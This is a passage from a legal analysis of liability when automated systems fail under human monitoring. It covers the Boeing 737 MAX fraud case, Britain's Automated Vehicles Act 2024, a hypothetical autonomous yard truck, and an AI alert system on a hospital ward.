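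Suppose the developer of the yard trucks changes their software so that when a truck's sensors disagree, an alarm sounds and the monitor must steer the truck by joystick from the control room. Meanwhile, the truck keeps rolling at walking pace. The screen shows nine fault codes but does not show that the sensors disagree. The developer's logs record 40 such handovers without an injury, but in 30 of them the monitor's first movement of the joystick was wrong. In the forty-first handover, a monitor steers the truck into a mechanic.

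On the French appeal court's reasoning, the developer would gain little by arguing that the monitor killed the mechanic, even though that is true in the most direct sense. The developer knew from its own logs that monitors usually got the first movement wrong, and it still counted them as the safeguard. It could have shown the cause on the screen, warned the logistics company about the 30 errors, or stopped describing the failure as one that monitors could handle. The logistics company would face its own charge if it had trained monitors only in exercises where they knew the alarm was coming.

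The logs of how people responded at each handover matter more than the injury record. A developer that counts all 40 handovers as successes because nobody was hurt is repeating Airbus's mistake of checking only whether the machine worked as designed. Having no such logs would be a poor defence in France, where a court can find it negligent to rely on people without checking how they perform. If the logs showed 39 correct responses out of 40, the developer's position would be much better, because it would seem to have had no particular reason to expect the fatal error.

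Courts in other countries might not convict on the same facts. In an English trial for corporate manslaughter, the 30 wrong movements would be strong evidence of a gross breach if senior managers had seen the figures and done nothing. In Arizona, prosecutors would still have to connect the decision to a high managerial agent.

In one respect, the truck's developer has less of an excuse than Airbus did. An airliner at 35,000 feet cannot stop while its crew works out what is wrong, so someone has to fly it when the autopilot disconnects. A truck at walking pace can brake, so a developer that could have made it stop safely but chose to hand control to a startled person would find it hard to argue that the handover was necessary.

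## Boeing 737 MAX: charged with deceiving the regulator, not with killing

Airbus had counted on pilots to handle a sudden loss of airspeed readings, and Boeing counted on them similarly when it designed the 737 MAX. Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. In 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to mislead the officials who decide how much training pilots need. Federal prosecutors never charged anyone with homicide, and the case against Boeing ended without a conviction.

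Boeing was the developer, the two airlines were the deployers and the pilots were the human monitors. Most pilots had never heard of the system that Boeing expected them to override if it failed.

### One sensor and a repeating command

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they made the nose rise. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated when the wing met the air at too steep an angle, but only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

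A false reading from that sensor could start a cycle, which investigators reconstructed in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*:

1. MCAS moved the stabilizer for up to about ten seconds, pushing the nose down.
2. The pilot pressed a switch on the control wheel, which stopped or reversed the movement.
3. Five seconds later, if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

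To end the cycle, the pilots had to flip two cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's electric controls, then adjust the stabilizer by hand.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation as "major", the same grade that Airbus gave the loss of airspeed readings. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem immediately, correct it with the ordinary controls and carry out a memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed manufacturers to assume this. But when Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, it moved the stabilizer without simulating the sensor failure. A bad sensor also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and sets off alerts about airspeed and altitude, so an airline crew would have several problems to recognise at once instead of the one that Boeing tested.

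Boeing's own simulator testing also contradicted its assumption. A company test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, and called the condition "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee (2020). Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. CBS News reported that the test data went back to 2012 and that six internal Boeing reports noted the result, but the company never told the FAA.

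The same fault occurred on three flights.

| Flight | What MCAS did | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Pushed the nose down several times | Used the cutout switches, on the advice of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Pushed the nose down more than 20 times | Countered each push with the wheel switches, but not the last few fully | 189 people died |
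| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Pushed the nose down four times | Apparently used the cutout switches, then reconnected the electric controls | 157 people died |

The two Lion Air flights used the same aircraft on consecutive days. The captain who landed it safely recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

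The crew that landed safely had an extra pilot who could think about the problem while the other two flew, which weakens any argument Boeing could make that the landing shows its assumption was reasonable. The Ethiopian crew's experience is worse for Boeing, because it shows that even pilots who found the right procedure could be in serious trouble if they found it late. After the first crash, the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and seem to have used them, but the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level.

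### Why prosecutors charged fraud

One group at the FAA decides whether a new aircraft is safe, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much training its pilots need. Training levels run from A, the lightest, to E. Boeing wanted no more than Level B for pilots moving from the previous 737, because they could complete Level B training on a tablet in a few hours. Level D would have required expensive sessions in a full-flight simulator and made the aircraft harder to sell.

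In the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admitted how it got Level B. In 2015 its staff told the training group that MCAS could activate only in a sharp, high-speed turn, which a normal passenger flight would never include. Boeing then extended MCAS to almost the aircraft's whole speed range, including the low speeds near take-off and landing. The training group did not know this when it provisionally chose Level B in August 2016.

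That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX noticed MCAS running at low speed in a simulator. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them.

The colleague was right about what they had said up to then, but what they did afterwards was criminal. A week later the chief technical pilot proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the training group's draft report, and in January 2017 he reminded the FAA to remove it because MCAS operated "way outside the normal operating envelope". Neither man told the group about the change. The group's final report omitted MCAS, as did the manuals and training materials that US airlines based on it.

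Federal law makes it a crime to conspire to defraud the United States, which includes obstructing a government agency's work by dishonest means. Prosecutors do not have to show that the government lost money or that anyone was hurt.

Prosecutors attributed the two technical pilots' knowledge to Boeing under respondeat superior. Boeing admitted that both men had acted within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, so prosecutors didn't have to combine what different employees knew. Doing so might have made Boeing look more honest, because prosecutors acknowledged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) that other employees had told the FAA's safety staff about the wider speed range. The information had therefore reached the FAA, but not the office that was deciding on training.

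### The trial of Mark Forkner

A grand jury indicted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, in October 2021. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud, which accused him of cheating the airlines that bought the aircraft. He was the only individual US prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX.

Forkner's central defence was that he was a scapegoat for wider failures in Boeing's corporate culture, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). This is persuasive as an account of what caused the crashes. Forkner had no part in the decision to rely on one sensor, and Boeing's managers had made Level B a goal of the whole programme. He wrote in a 2014 email that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". A prosecutor could use the email as evidence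 of a motive to lie, but it also supports the defence because it shows how much pressure he felt from above.

Forkner's acquittal did not clear Boeing, which had already admitted the conspiracy and promised not to contradict its admission. The two cases also involved different crimes, since Boeing was accused of defrauding the FAA and Forkner of defrauding the airlines. Like BP after Deepwater Horizon, Boeing accepted guilt based on the conduct of employees whom no jury convicted.

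### Two settlements and a rejected plea

Boeing's first settlement, in January 2021, was a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors filed the conspiracy charge and promised to drop it after three years if Boeing paid and improved its controls against fraud. They did not require an outside monitor, partly because they thought the misconduct was not widespread and senior management had not facilitated it.

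Families of the dead objected that prosecutors had negotiated the agreement without consulting them. The Justice Department had assumed that the passengers and crew did not legally count as victims of a fraud on the FAA. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. He later wrote that the conspiracy might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", Insurance Journal reported. But he held that he had no power to change the agreement.

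In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, prosecutors said Boeing had breached the agreement. They found that it had not extended its anti-fraud controls to its factories. At a South Carolina plant, for instance, workers had marked tasks on another model, the 787, as complete when they were not, and Boeing relied on such records when it certified to the FAA that an aircraft was fit to fly.

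Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July 2024. Judge O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because it let Boeing veto the government's choice of monitor. In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors dropped the demand for a guilty plea and signed a non-prosecution agreement.

| Payment | 2021 agreement | New money under the 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
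| Fund for victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Compensation for airlines | $1,770 million | None |
| Spending on compliance, quality and safety | No set amount | $455 million |
| Total | $2,513.6 million | $1,143.1 million |

Boeing saved $243.6 million because pilots did not need simulator training. The two penalties together equal twice that amount, which prosecutors treated as the legal maximum. They could have calculated the same total if neither aircraft had crashed. The penalties were still far larger than the French fines on Airbus and Air France for manslaughter.

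### The government's reasons and the families' objections

Prosecutors argued in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report* (2025) that the agreement secured immediate benefits and avoided the risk of losing at trial. They said Boeing had improved its compliance programme and the FAA now had inspectors working full-time at Boeing's main factories. Relatives of more than 110 victims supported a settlement or did not oppose one. One relative wrote that "the grief resurfaces every time" the case came up in court.

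Nearly 100 families opposed the agreement, according to Yamat and Stengle (2025), in *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge*. They objected that:

- Boeing would choose its own compliance consultant, with no independent monitor;
- the penalty was below the true maximum;
- compensation payments were helping the company buy its way out of a conviction;
- the time limit for refiling the charge had passed, so prosecutors could not enforce the deal; and
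- the government had bypassed the judge by signing before he ruled.

The last objection was especially strong. Prosecutors need a judge's approval to dismiss a federal charge, but they had agreed not to pursue this one even if O'Connor refused. The families asked him to appoint a special prosecutor, but he declined.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he agreed with much of what the families said. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for public safety. He called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession. Nadia Milleron, whose daughter died in Ethiopia, made the same point to Fortune (2025). But O'Connor held that precedent barred him from substituting his view of the public interest for the prosecutors' unless they had acted in bad faith.

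The confession is a convincing answer to the government. O'Connor's response to the government's other argument, that Forkner's acquittal showed the risk of a trial, is weaker. He wrote that Forkner's scapegoat defence was consistent with the case against Boeing, which he thought was aimed at the company's culture. But the facts Boeing admitted are almost entirely about two technical pilots. A conspiracy needs at least two people, so without the confession, jurors who thought Forkner was honest might well have acquitted Boeing too.

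Paul Cassell, a lawyer for many of the families, argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025) that a judge can block a dismissal that is clearly against the public interest. In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (31 March 2026), three judges held that the law on victims' rights gave them no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal was right, so they did not settle the point. They also found that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately in 2025, and that the government could still refile the charge if Boeing broke the new agreement. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

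### Why a lie is easier to prove

In 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice called the fraud charge "the most serious readily provable offense". Part of the reason is that federal manslaughter law mostly covers places under special federal control, such as American ships and military bases, and the planes were foreign airliners that crashed abroad. State prosecutors might have argued that the crime began where Boeing designed the aircraft, but that case would have been difficult.

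To prove homicide, prosecutors would have needed to show that someone's design decision was grossly careless even though it followed FAA guidance, and to link it to each death despite the faulty sensors, the incomplete maintenance log and the pilots' responses. To prove fraud, they had to show what two people knew on a particular date and what those people then told, or did not tell, the FAA. The evidence was a chat message and a few emails. The fraud was complete more than a year before the first crash, so the pilots' actions could not be a defence.

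Prosecutors made a similar choice with Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise's report to the US car safety regulator left out the dragging, although employees knew about it. In November 2024 the company admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The criminal case did not decide whether Cruise had been careless to release software that could keep driving with a person underneath the car.

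### What the fraud case left unjudged

The conspiracy concerned the speeds at which MCAS could activate. If the two technical pilots had told the truth, the FAA might have required simulator training, which might have saved both flights. But MCAS would still have relied on one sensor. No criminal court considered whether that design, the repeating command or the "major" classification was grossly negligent. The facts that Boeing admitted did not include the ten-second test result. In 2024 some of the victims' families asked O'Connor to consider a longer version of events, their *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024), but the case ended without a trial to test it.

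The charge also made the FAA the victim, although the House committee had called the agency's oversight of Boeing "grossly insufficient". A prosecutor who must prove that an agency was deceived has little reason to ask whether it should have discovered the truth itself. Similarly, in the San Bruno case, a jury convicted PG&E of obstructing investigators but did not consider who had caused the deaths.

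Civil courts have not punished Boeing for the deaths either. Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, and in return the families gave up punitive damages, so juries in those cases decide only how much compensation to award. In August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

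Relying on fraud charges also gives developers a reason not to investigate. Suppose a safety regulator asks the developer of the yard trucks how quickly monitors respond to an alarm. The developer answers four seconds, although its own tests showed ten. At 1.5 metres a second, a truck travels 6 metres in four seconds and 15 metres in ten. If the truck kills a mechanic 10 metres away, prosecutors can charge the developer over the false answer without proving that this monitor would have reacted in time. But if the developer had never run the tests and had told the regulator so, it would have committed no fraud, even though the truck would still have killed the mechanic.

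## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: moving criminal responsibility away from the driver

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, when an authorised self-driving car drives itself badly, the person in the driving seat usually commits no driving offence, and neither does the company that developed the car. The company answers to a regulator instead, and risks prosecution mainly if it hides or falsifies safety information. The Act makes in advance a choice similar to the one US prosecutors made with Boeing, which they found easier to charge with deceiving a regulator than with killing anyone. Most of these rules for self-driving cars are not yet in force.

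### The problem of passivity

Parliament largely followed the recommendations in the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), which followed a four-year review. Respondents pointed to a "problem of passivity", the same human weakness at monitoring that the NTSB described after the Tempe crash. The Law Commissions concluded that the law needed to distinguish clearly between systems that require attention and systems that do not, and that nobody using a system that does not require attention should be held responsible for failing to notice a problem.

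The Act draws that line with a self-driving test. A vehicle passes only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car might pass on motorways but fail in towns. The transport secretary then authorises each self-driving feature for particular locations and conditions.

Some countries expect the person in the seat to respond to certain events without a request from the car, as French law does for emergency vehicles. The Law Commissions rejected such duties because someone who may lawfully ignore the road might not hear a siren, and even attentive drivers often fail to control a car after a tyre bursts. If the software cannot handle an event like this, it must request a takeover in good time or bring the car to a safe stop. A developer therefore can't count on a person to recognise a fault unprompted, as Boeing did.

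### Three roles

The **user-in-charge** is a person inside the vehicle who could control it but isn't, because an authorised feature is driving. They must hold a driving licence, be fit to drive and stay awake, and may not use a mobile phone, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024).

The **authorised self-driving entity** is the company that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation. It will normally be the developer, whether a carmaker, a software company or a partnership of the two. It has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test.

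The **licensed operator** oversees vehicles that can travel without a user-in-charge, such as robotaxis carrying only passengers. It is the deployer and must detect and deal with problems during the journey. One company can be both the authorised entity and the operator.

The user-in-charge has nothing to monitor while the car drives itself, unlike a human monitor such as Rafaela Vasquez. The role becomes demanding only when the car signals the person to take over.

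### When the person in the seat is immune

Under section 47, a user-in-charge is not guilty of offences that result from how the car drives itself. This covers everything from speeding to causing death by dangerous driving. The section also protects someone who has just taken over, if an offence results from what the car did earlier and a careful and competent driver could not have avoided it.

Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations:

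- The car has issued a valid request to take over, and the time allowed for responding has run out.
- The user has left the car parked or stopped illegally.
- The car has used a road without paying a required toll or charge.
- The user has tampered with the car so that it drives itself somewhere it is not authorised to, or knows that someone else has.

For other purposes, section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver. A drunk user still commits an offence, and the user must still arrange insurance and make sure children wear seatbelts.

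The Act also creates two offences that a user could commit, each carrying up to life imprisonment if it causes a death. The first is switching on the self-driving feature when it would be obvious to a careful user that the vehicle's condition makes it dangerous. The second is using a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it, unless the vehicle is authorised to travel that way and a licensed operator is overseeing it. A user could commit the second offence by climbing into the back seat of a car that needs a user-in-charge.

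A defendant who claims the immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the time for taking over had not run out. Much of the proof will be in the car's records. The Law Commissions recommended that every authorised vehicle record when its self-driving system switches on and off, which would help with the first point. But as the Tesla cases show, a driver may depend on the manufacturer to produce and explain such records.

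### A takeover request that nobody answers

The Act defines a "transition demand" as a request to take over driving, and the "transition period" as the time allowed for responding. It does not set the length of that period. The Law Commissions found no clear evidence on how long people need to return to driving, although some reviews suggested that ten seconds might be adequate.

Suppose a car with a ten-second transition period is driving itself along a motorway at 60 mph while its user watches a film on the built-in screen. The car comes to roadworks it cannot handle.

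| Time | What happens | User | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 seconds | The car drives itself | Immune | Answers to the regulator for how the car drives |
| 0 seconds | An alarm sounds, the seat vibrates and the film cuts out | Immune | Must have made the request noticeable |
| 0 to 10 seconds | The user ignores the alarm while the car travels about 270 metres | Still immune | Must keep the car driving safely and legally |
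| 10 seconds | The car gives a second alert | Immunity ends | Must have allowed enough time to take over |
| 10 to 25 seconds | The car slows and stops in its lane | Can be prosecuted as the driver | Must have designed a safe response to the user's silence |
| 40 seconds | A van hits the stationary car and its driver dies | May be guilty of causing the death | Faces sanctions if the stop broke the authorisation rules |

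If the car had hit a motorcyclist after six seconds, the user would have been immune, even if taking over at once would have prevented the crash. The transition period is meant to give people time to work out what is happening, and they could not use that time properly if they were already responsible for everything the car did. The immunity also covers someone who is ignoring the alarm, which seems generous.

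A user who ignores the car's request to take over loses immunity, but ignoring it is not itself an offence. If the car then parks safely and legally at the side of the road, the user has committed no offence. The Law Commissions expected the user to become liable for anything the car did once immunity was lost, including stopping unnecessarily on a motorway and possibly dangerous driving. Section 49 seems narrower, because it treats the user as a driver who behaved as the user actually did, and attributes the car's movements to the user only if the user caused them.

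Prosecutors would argue that the user brought about the stop by ignoring two alarms. That argument should succeed against a user who heard the alarms but wanted to finish the film. Prosecutors would still have to prove the rest of the offence, including that the user's conduct was a cause of the van driver's death.

Suppose instead that at ten seconds the car brakes violently in front of the van, breaching the requirement to deal safely with a user who does not take over. The user is then immune again for an offence that results from the braking. The defendant needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

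The user might also have had a heart attack. The Law Commissions called the existing law on medical emergencies at the wheel unsatisfactory and recommended a specific defence for Scotland, but the Act's sections on immunity do not contain one.

The protection may also have a gap for users who do respond. In an example from the Law Commissions, a car turns the wrong way into a one-way street and the user takes over too late to correct it. Section 47 appears to protect that user. But if the car had asked the user to take over, section 48 would remove the protection as soon as the transition period ended, and its wording makes no exception for someone who took over in time. A careful driver would still have an answer to a charge of dangerous driving, but perhaps not to an offence that requires no fault. The Department for Transport describes the protection as covering a vehicle that "hands back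 control", so a court might well read section 48 more narrowly.

### What the company faces

The Act uses the term "traffic infraction" for anything an authorised car does that would be an offence if a human driver did it. The regulator must assume that nothing can be proved about that hypothetical driver's mental state. It can therefore treat running a red light as an infraction without asking what the software detected or what anyone at the company knew. This avoids the questions about a company's mental state that the courts found difficult in the PG&E case.

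The regulator can order the company to prevent similar infractions or compensate other road users, or it can impose a financial penalty. It can also restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, which might cost a company far more than a fine if it took thousands of cars out of service. These sanctions are not automatic, and the Law Commissions wanted the regulator to find out why the infraction had happened before choosing one.

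The criminal offences concern information.

| Offence | Who can commit it | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to answer a formal request for information, or answering falsely | The company, or an individual named in the request | 2 years |
| Giving the regulator false or misleading safety information, or failing to provide what it requires | The company | 5 years |
| Destroying, hiding or altering safety information that the regulator requires | Anyone | 5 years |
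| Committing either of the two previous offences, where the concealed danger leads to death or serious injury | Whoever committed the earlier offence | 14 years |

The courts can imprison individuals but can only fine a company. A company accused of giving false information has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

The aggravated offence in section 25 applies only if accurate information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then killed or seriously injured someone. The Law Commissions gave the example of a company that conceals two failed tests, one with a cyclist and one with a pedestrian, that both show its sensors work badly at night. The company would be guilty if the same weakness later made a car hit a tree at night, killing the people inside, but not if it had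 concealed only a problem at night and the crash happened by day.

Prosecutors do not have to prove that the regulator would have kept the car off the road if it had known the truth. But the defendant can defeat the aggravated charge by proving that the deception no longer had a significant effect on the risk, for instance because a software update had since fixed the sensors.

An offence like this would have suited the Boeing case, in which the charge itself did not include the 346 deaths. It also makes it harder for a developer to escape liability by never testing how fast people respond, which is how the developer in the last section avoided a fraud charge. Under the scheme the Law Commissions proposed, a company would have to justify the length of its transition period before being authorised, and would struggle to do that without tests.

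### The managers who can be charged

Regulations can require each company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it gives the regulator. If the company commits one of the basic information offences, the nominated individual commits it too, unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the company's offence or connived in it, which means they knew about it or deliberately ignored it.

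The Law Commissions originally proposed making senior managers liable for neglect as well. Developers objected that this could punish directors who had little to do with the safety evidence but miss the engineers who understood it best. The final definition of a senior manager therefore includes people who play a significant role in organising the activities that the information concerns, even if they do not run the company.

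The nominated individual can be convicted even when the company is not. Under section 26, the court must ignore the company's due diligence defence when deciding whether the individual is guilty. A company might prove that it had set up a careful system for checking test data, but the individual might be unable to prove that they had used it properly. The Law Commissions wanted this person to hold a senior position, but section 15, which allows for the nomination, does not require it. Unless the regulations do, a company could create a new moral crumple zone in the office by nominating someone who signs the safety documents but has little power over the testing.

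It is less clear whether managers risk the 14-year sentence. Section 25 applies to a "person" who has committed the basic offence of giving false information, which in law includes a nominated individual or conniving manager. But the Department for Transport describes this version of the aggravated offence as one that a regulated company commits. The Act's wording supports including managers, and a prison sentence would make little sense if only companies could commit this version.

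### Does responsibility move to the company?

Lawyers and officials often describe the Act as a transfer of liability, a description that is accurate for regulation but misleading for criminal liability. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*, a law firm's guide, says the self-driving entity will be "primarily responsible for offences". The government's notes on the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* refer to companies that "will assume liability for the way that an automated vehicle drives".

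Suppose an authorised car runs a red light and kills a cyclist. A human driver who did this might be guilty of causing death by dangerous driving, which carries up to life imprisonment. The user-in-charge is immune, and the developer's liability depends on what it knew and what it told the regulator.

If the developer had disclosed that its software sometimes misread traffic lights in low sun, and the regulator had authorised the car anyway, the death alone would not make the developer guilty of an offence under the Act, though it might face a penalty or lose its authorisation. If the developer had concealed the test results, it could be guilty of the aggravated offence. In either case, prosecutors could still consider corporate manslaughter, or section 250 if a senior manager had committed a crime, but they would have to prove much more than that the car ran a red light.

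Criminal responsibility for the driving mostly disappears. The company takes on regulatory responsibility for it, along with criminal responsibility for its own honesty. The Law Commissions intended this because they did not think it right to prosecute a company simply because a human driver would be prosecuted in similar circumstances, and they hoped a less punitive system would encourage companies to learn from mistakes.

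There is a good argument for treating a developer differently from a driver. A driver is responsible only for their own mistakes, but a developer whose software may drive 10,000 cars would be responsible for the mistakes of all of them. If human drivers of those cars would have killed 20 people and the software kills ten, the developer has prevented ten deaths but could face ten charges of causing death by dangerous driving.

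That argument is weaker when the developer knew about a fault and could have fixed it cheaply. Disclosing the fault protects the developer from the information offences, even if it then takes months to release an update. Much will therefore depend on the financial penalties. The Act leaves ministers to set the maximum and lets them base it on the company's turnover. If the maximum is low, a developer that discloses a fault but is slow to fix it would have little to fear except losing its authorisation, which a regulator might hesitate to withdraw from a popular service.

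The victim's family can seek compensation without waiting for any of this. Under the earlier *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim without proof of fault and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

### What is in force

The first changes to take effect were modest. The existing offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. A permit scheme for automated passenger services followed on 15 May.

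The official text of the Act, updated to 11 June 2026, still marked all of Part 1 as not in force. That part contains the self-driving test, the regulator's sanctions and the information offences. The user's immunity also depends on Part 1, because only a vehicle authorised under it can have a user-in-charge. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

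The government opened a consultation on the draft principles on 17 June, according to its *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft contained ten principles, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. When it closed, nobody in Britain could yet claim the immunity.

Much of the detail was also undecided. A call for evidence that ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026 contained 125 questions, according to SHMA's *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation* (2026). They covered takeover requests, operator licences and sanctions. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* notes that they even covered users' responsibility for offences.

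The government has settled more about passenger services. Digital Policy Alert reports that permits can last up to five years and that safety drivers in the pilot period must hold a taxi or private hire licence. But Uber and the British developer Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service in September 2026 without using a permit. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars run under ordinary private hire licences, which legally require a human driver. The service won't test the new liability rules, though it may show how well the software handles London traffic.

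### Who is not protected

*Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the drivers in those London cars as sitting ready to intervene. A car that needs someone to monitor it does not pass the self-driving test, so its safety driver is legally an ordinary driver with no immunity. This is much the same legal position as that of the safety driver in Tempe. The research on passivity applies to this job more than almost any other, but the Act protects only people who are no longer legally required to monitor the car.

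Users of driver assistance remain legally the driver, but the Act tries to protect them from misleading advertising. Regulations that take effect on 7 January 2027 will reserve certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The Law Commissions had suggested restricting terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless". A separate offence covers other marketing that could make people think they need not watch the road. These rules may prevent some crashes, but a driver who crashes after believing the advertising has no immunity.

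Remote staff do not have the user-in-charge's immunity, because a user-in-charge must be inside the vehicle. The operating organisation is responsible for oversight, but an employee who makes a terrible mistake could still face a charge such as gross negligence manslaughter. An employee who steers a car remotely might also count as its driver. The Law Commissions warned that these employees may struggle to judge distance on flat screens, become bored, or receive too much information when they oversee several vehicles.

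They also warned operators to employ enough staff for the busiest times. Suppose five people oversee 100 cars, and each request for help takes four minutes. Ten requests an hour give them 40 minutes of work to share. If a flash flood stops 60 cars at once, they have 240 minutes of work, and the last passengers will wait about 48 minutes. If a lorry hits one of the waiting cars, the operator's staffing is a more obvious failure than anything the employees did. The regulator could penalise the operator for breaching its licence, and prosecutors would have little reason to charge the employee overseeing that car.

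Germany gives remote oversight to an individual. Under its 2021 law on autonomous driving, a vehicle that travels without a driver must have a human technical supervisor who can deactivate it remotely and approve its proposed manoeuvres. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, the car might stop and propose crossing a solid line, and the supervisor would decide whether to allow it. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously, so the passivity problem is less severe. But a supervisor who carelessly approved a manoeuvre that killed a cyclist could face prosecution for negligent homicide, and the law makes that person easy to identify. For cars with someone in the driving seat, German law also requires that person to respond to "obvious circumstances" without a request, a duty that the Law Commissions thought too demanding.

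The British Act would not help the monitor at the freight depot, who works in a control room rather than inside a truck and has to watch the trucks throughout the shift. The Law Commissions also left out places with restricted access, such as ports and quarries, because they thought workplace safety law and the land occupier's liability were sufficient there.

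## AI in a hospital: dividing a death between developer, hospital and clinician

A nurse who supervises patients through an AI system may have more to watch than one person can manage. Courts still judge the nurse by the standards of the nursing profession, and the hospital owes its patients a duty that it cannot pass on to the software vendor.

### Four versions of a death on the ward

In this invented example, a hospital buys an AI system that reads the pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level and blood tests of every patient on two wards, and alerts a nurse when a patient seems to be getting worse. At night, one nurse uses it to watch 40 beds. When the system arrived, managers stopped the rounds in which staff examined every patient every four hours.

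In a 12-hour shift the system raises about 90 alerts, of which nine are genuine. A proper check takes ten minutes, so a nurse who never took a break could check only 72 of them. On average, about two of the 18 left unchecked would be genuine.

One night a patient recovering from bowel surgery dies.

| Version | What happened | Most promising civil claim in England |
|---|---|---|
| Missed case | The patient had an infection, but a heart drug kept the pulse slow and the system raised no alert | Against the hospital for stopping the rounds, or the developer for poor testing |
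| Dismissed alert | The system correctly warned of the infection, but the nurse closed the alert | Against the hospital for the nurse's mistake |
| Wrong alert | The system warned of an infection and the nurse gave fluids under the hospital's protocol, but the patient had heart failure and the fluids were fatal | Against the hospital or the developer for the faulty output |
| Unchecked alert | The system correctly warned of the infection while the nurse was busy with other alerts | Against the hospital for its staffing |

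### The nurse's judgement

In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a guide to what the taskforce's legal statement means for medical cases, the law firm Clyde & Co expects courts to keep using the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. Under that test, professionals are not negligent if a responsible body of opinion in their profession supports what they did and that opinion withstands logical analysis.

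If the nurse dismissed a correct alert, a court would want to know how. A nurse who examined the patient, found nothing wrong and wrote that down has a good defence, even though the system was right. The defence is poor if the nurse had time to examine the patient but closed the alert from the desk because most alerts are false. Clyde & Co advises clinicians who use chatbots to record why they agreed with the output, and recording why they disagreed seems at least as important.

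In the taskforce's view, professionals risk a finding of negligence if they don't understand a tool or don't oversee its output properly. The nurse would run that risk by following a wrong alert when the patient's notes showed a history of heart failure, which was a reason to doubt the alert. If nothing suggested that the alert was wrong, the nurse acted reasonably and was not negligent.

Some AI errors are impossible for a clinician to catch. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, points out that a hospital may buy an AI system because it detects patterns in scans that people cannot see, so a doctor cannot verify its output by looking at the scan. That objection is strong for tumour detection but weaker on the ward, where a nurse with ten free minutes can examine the patient.

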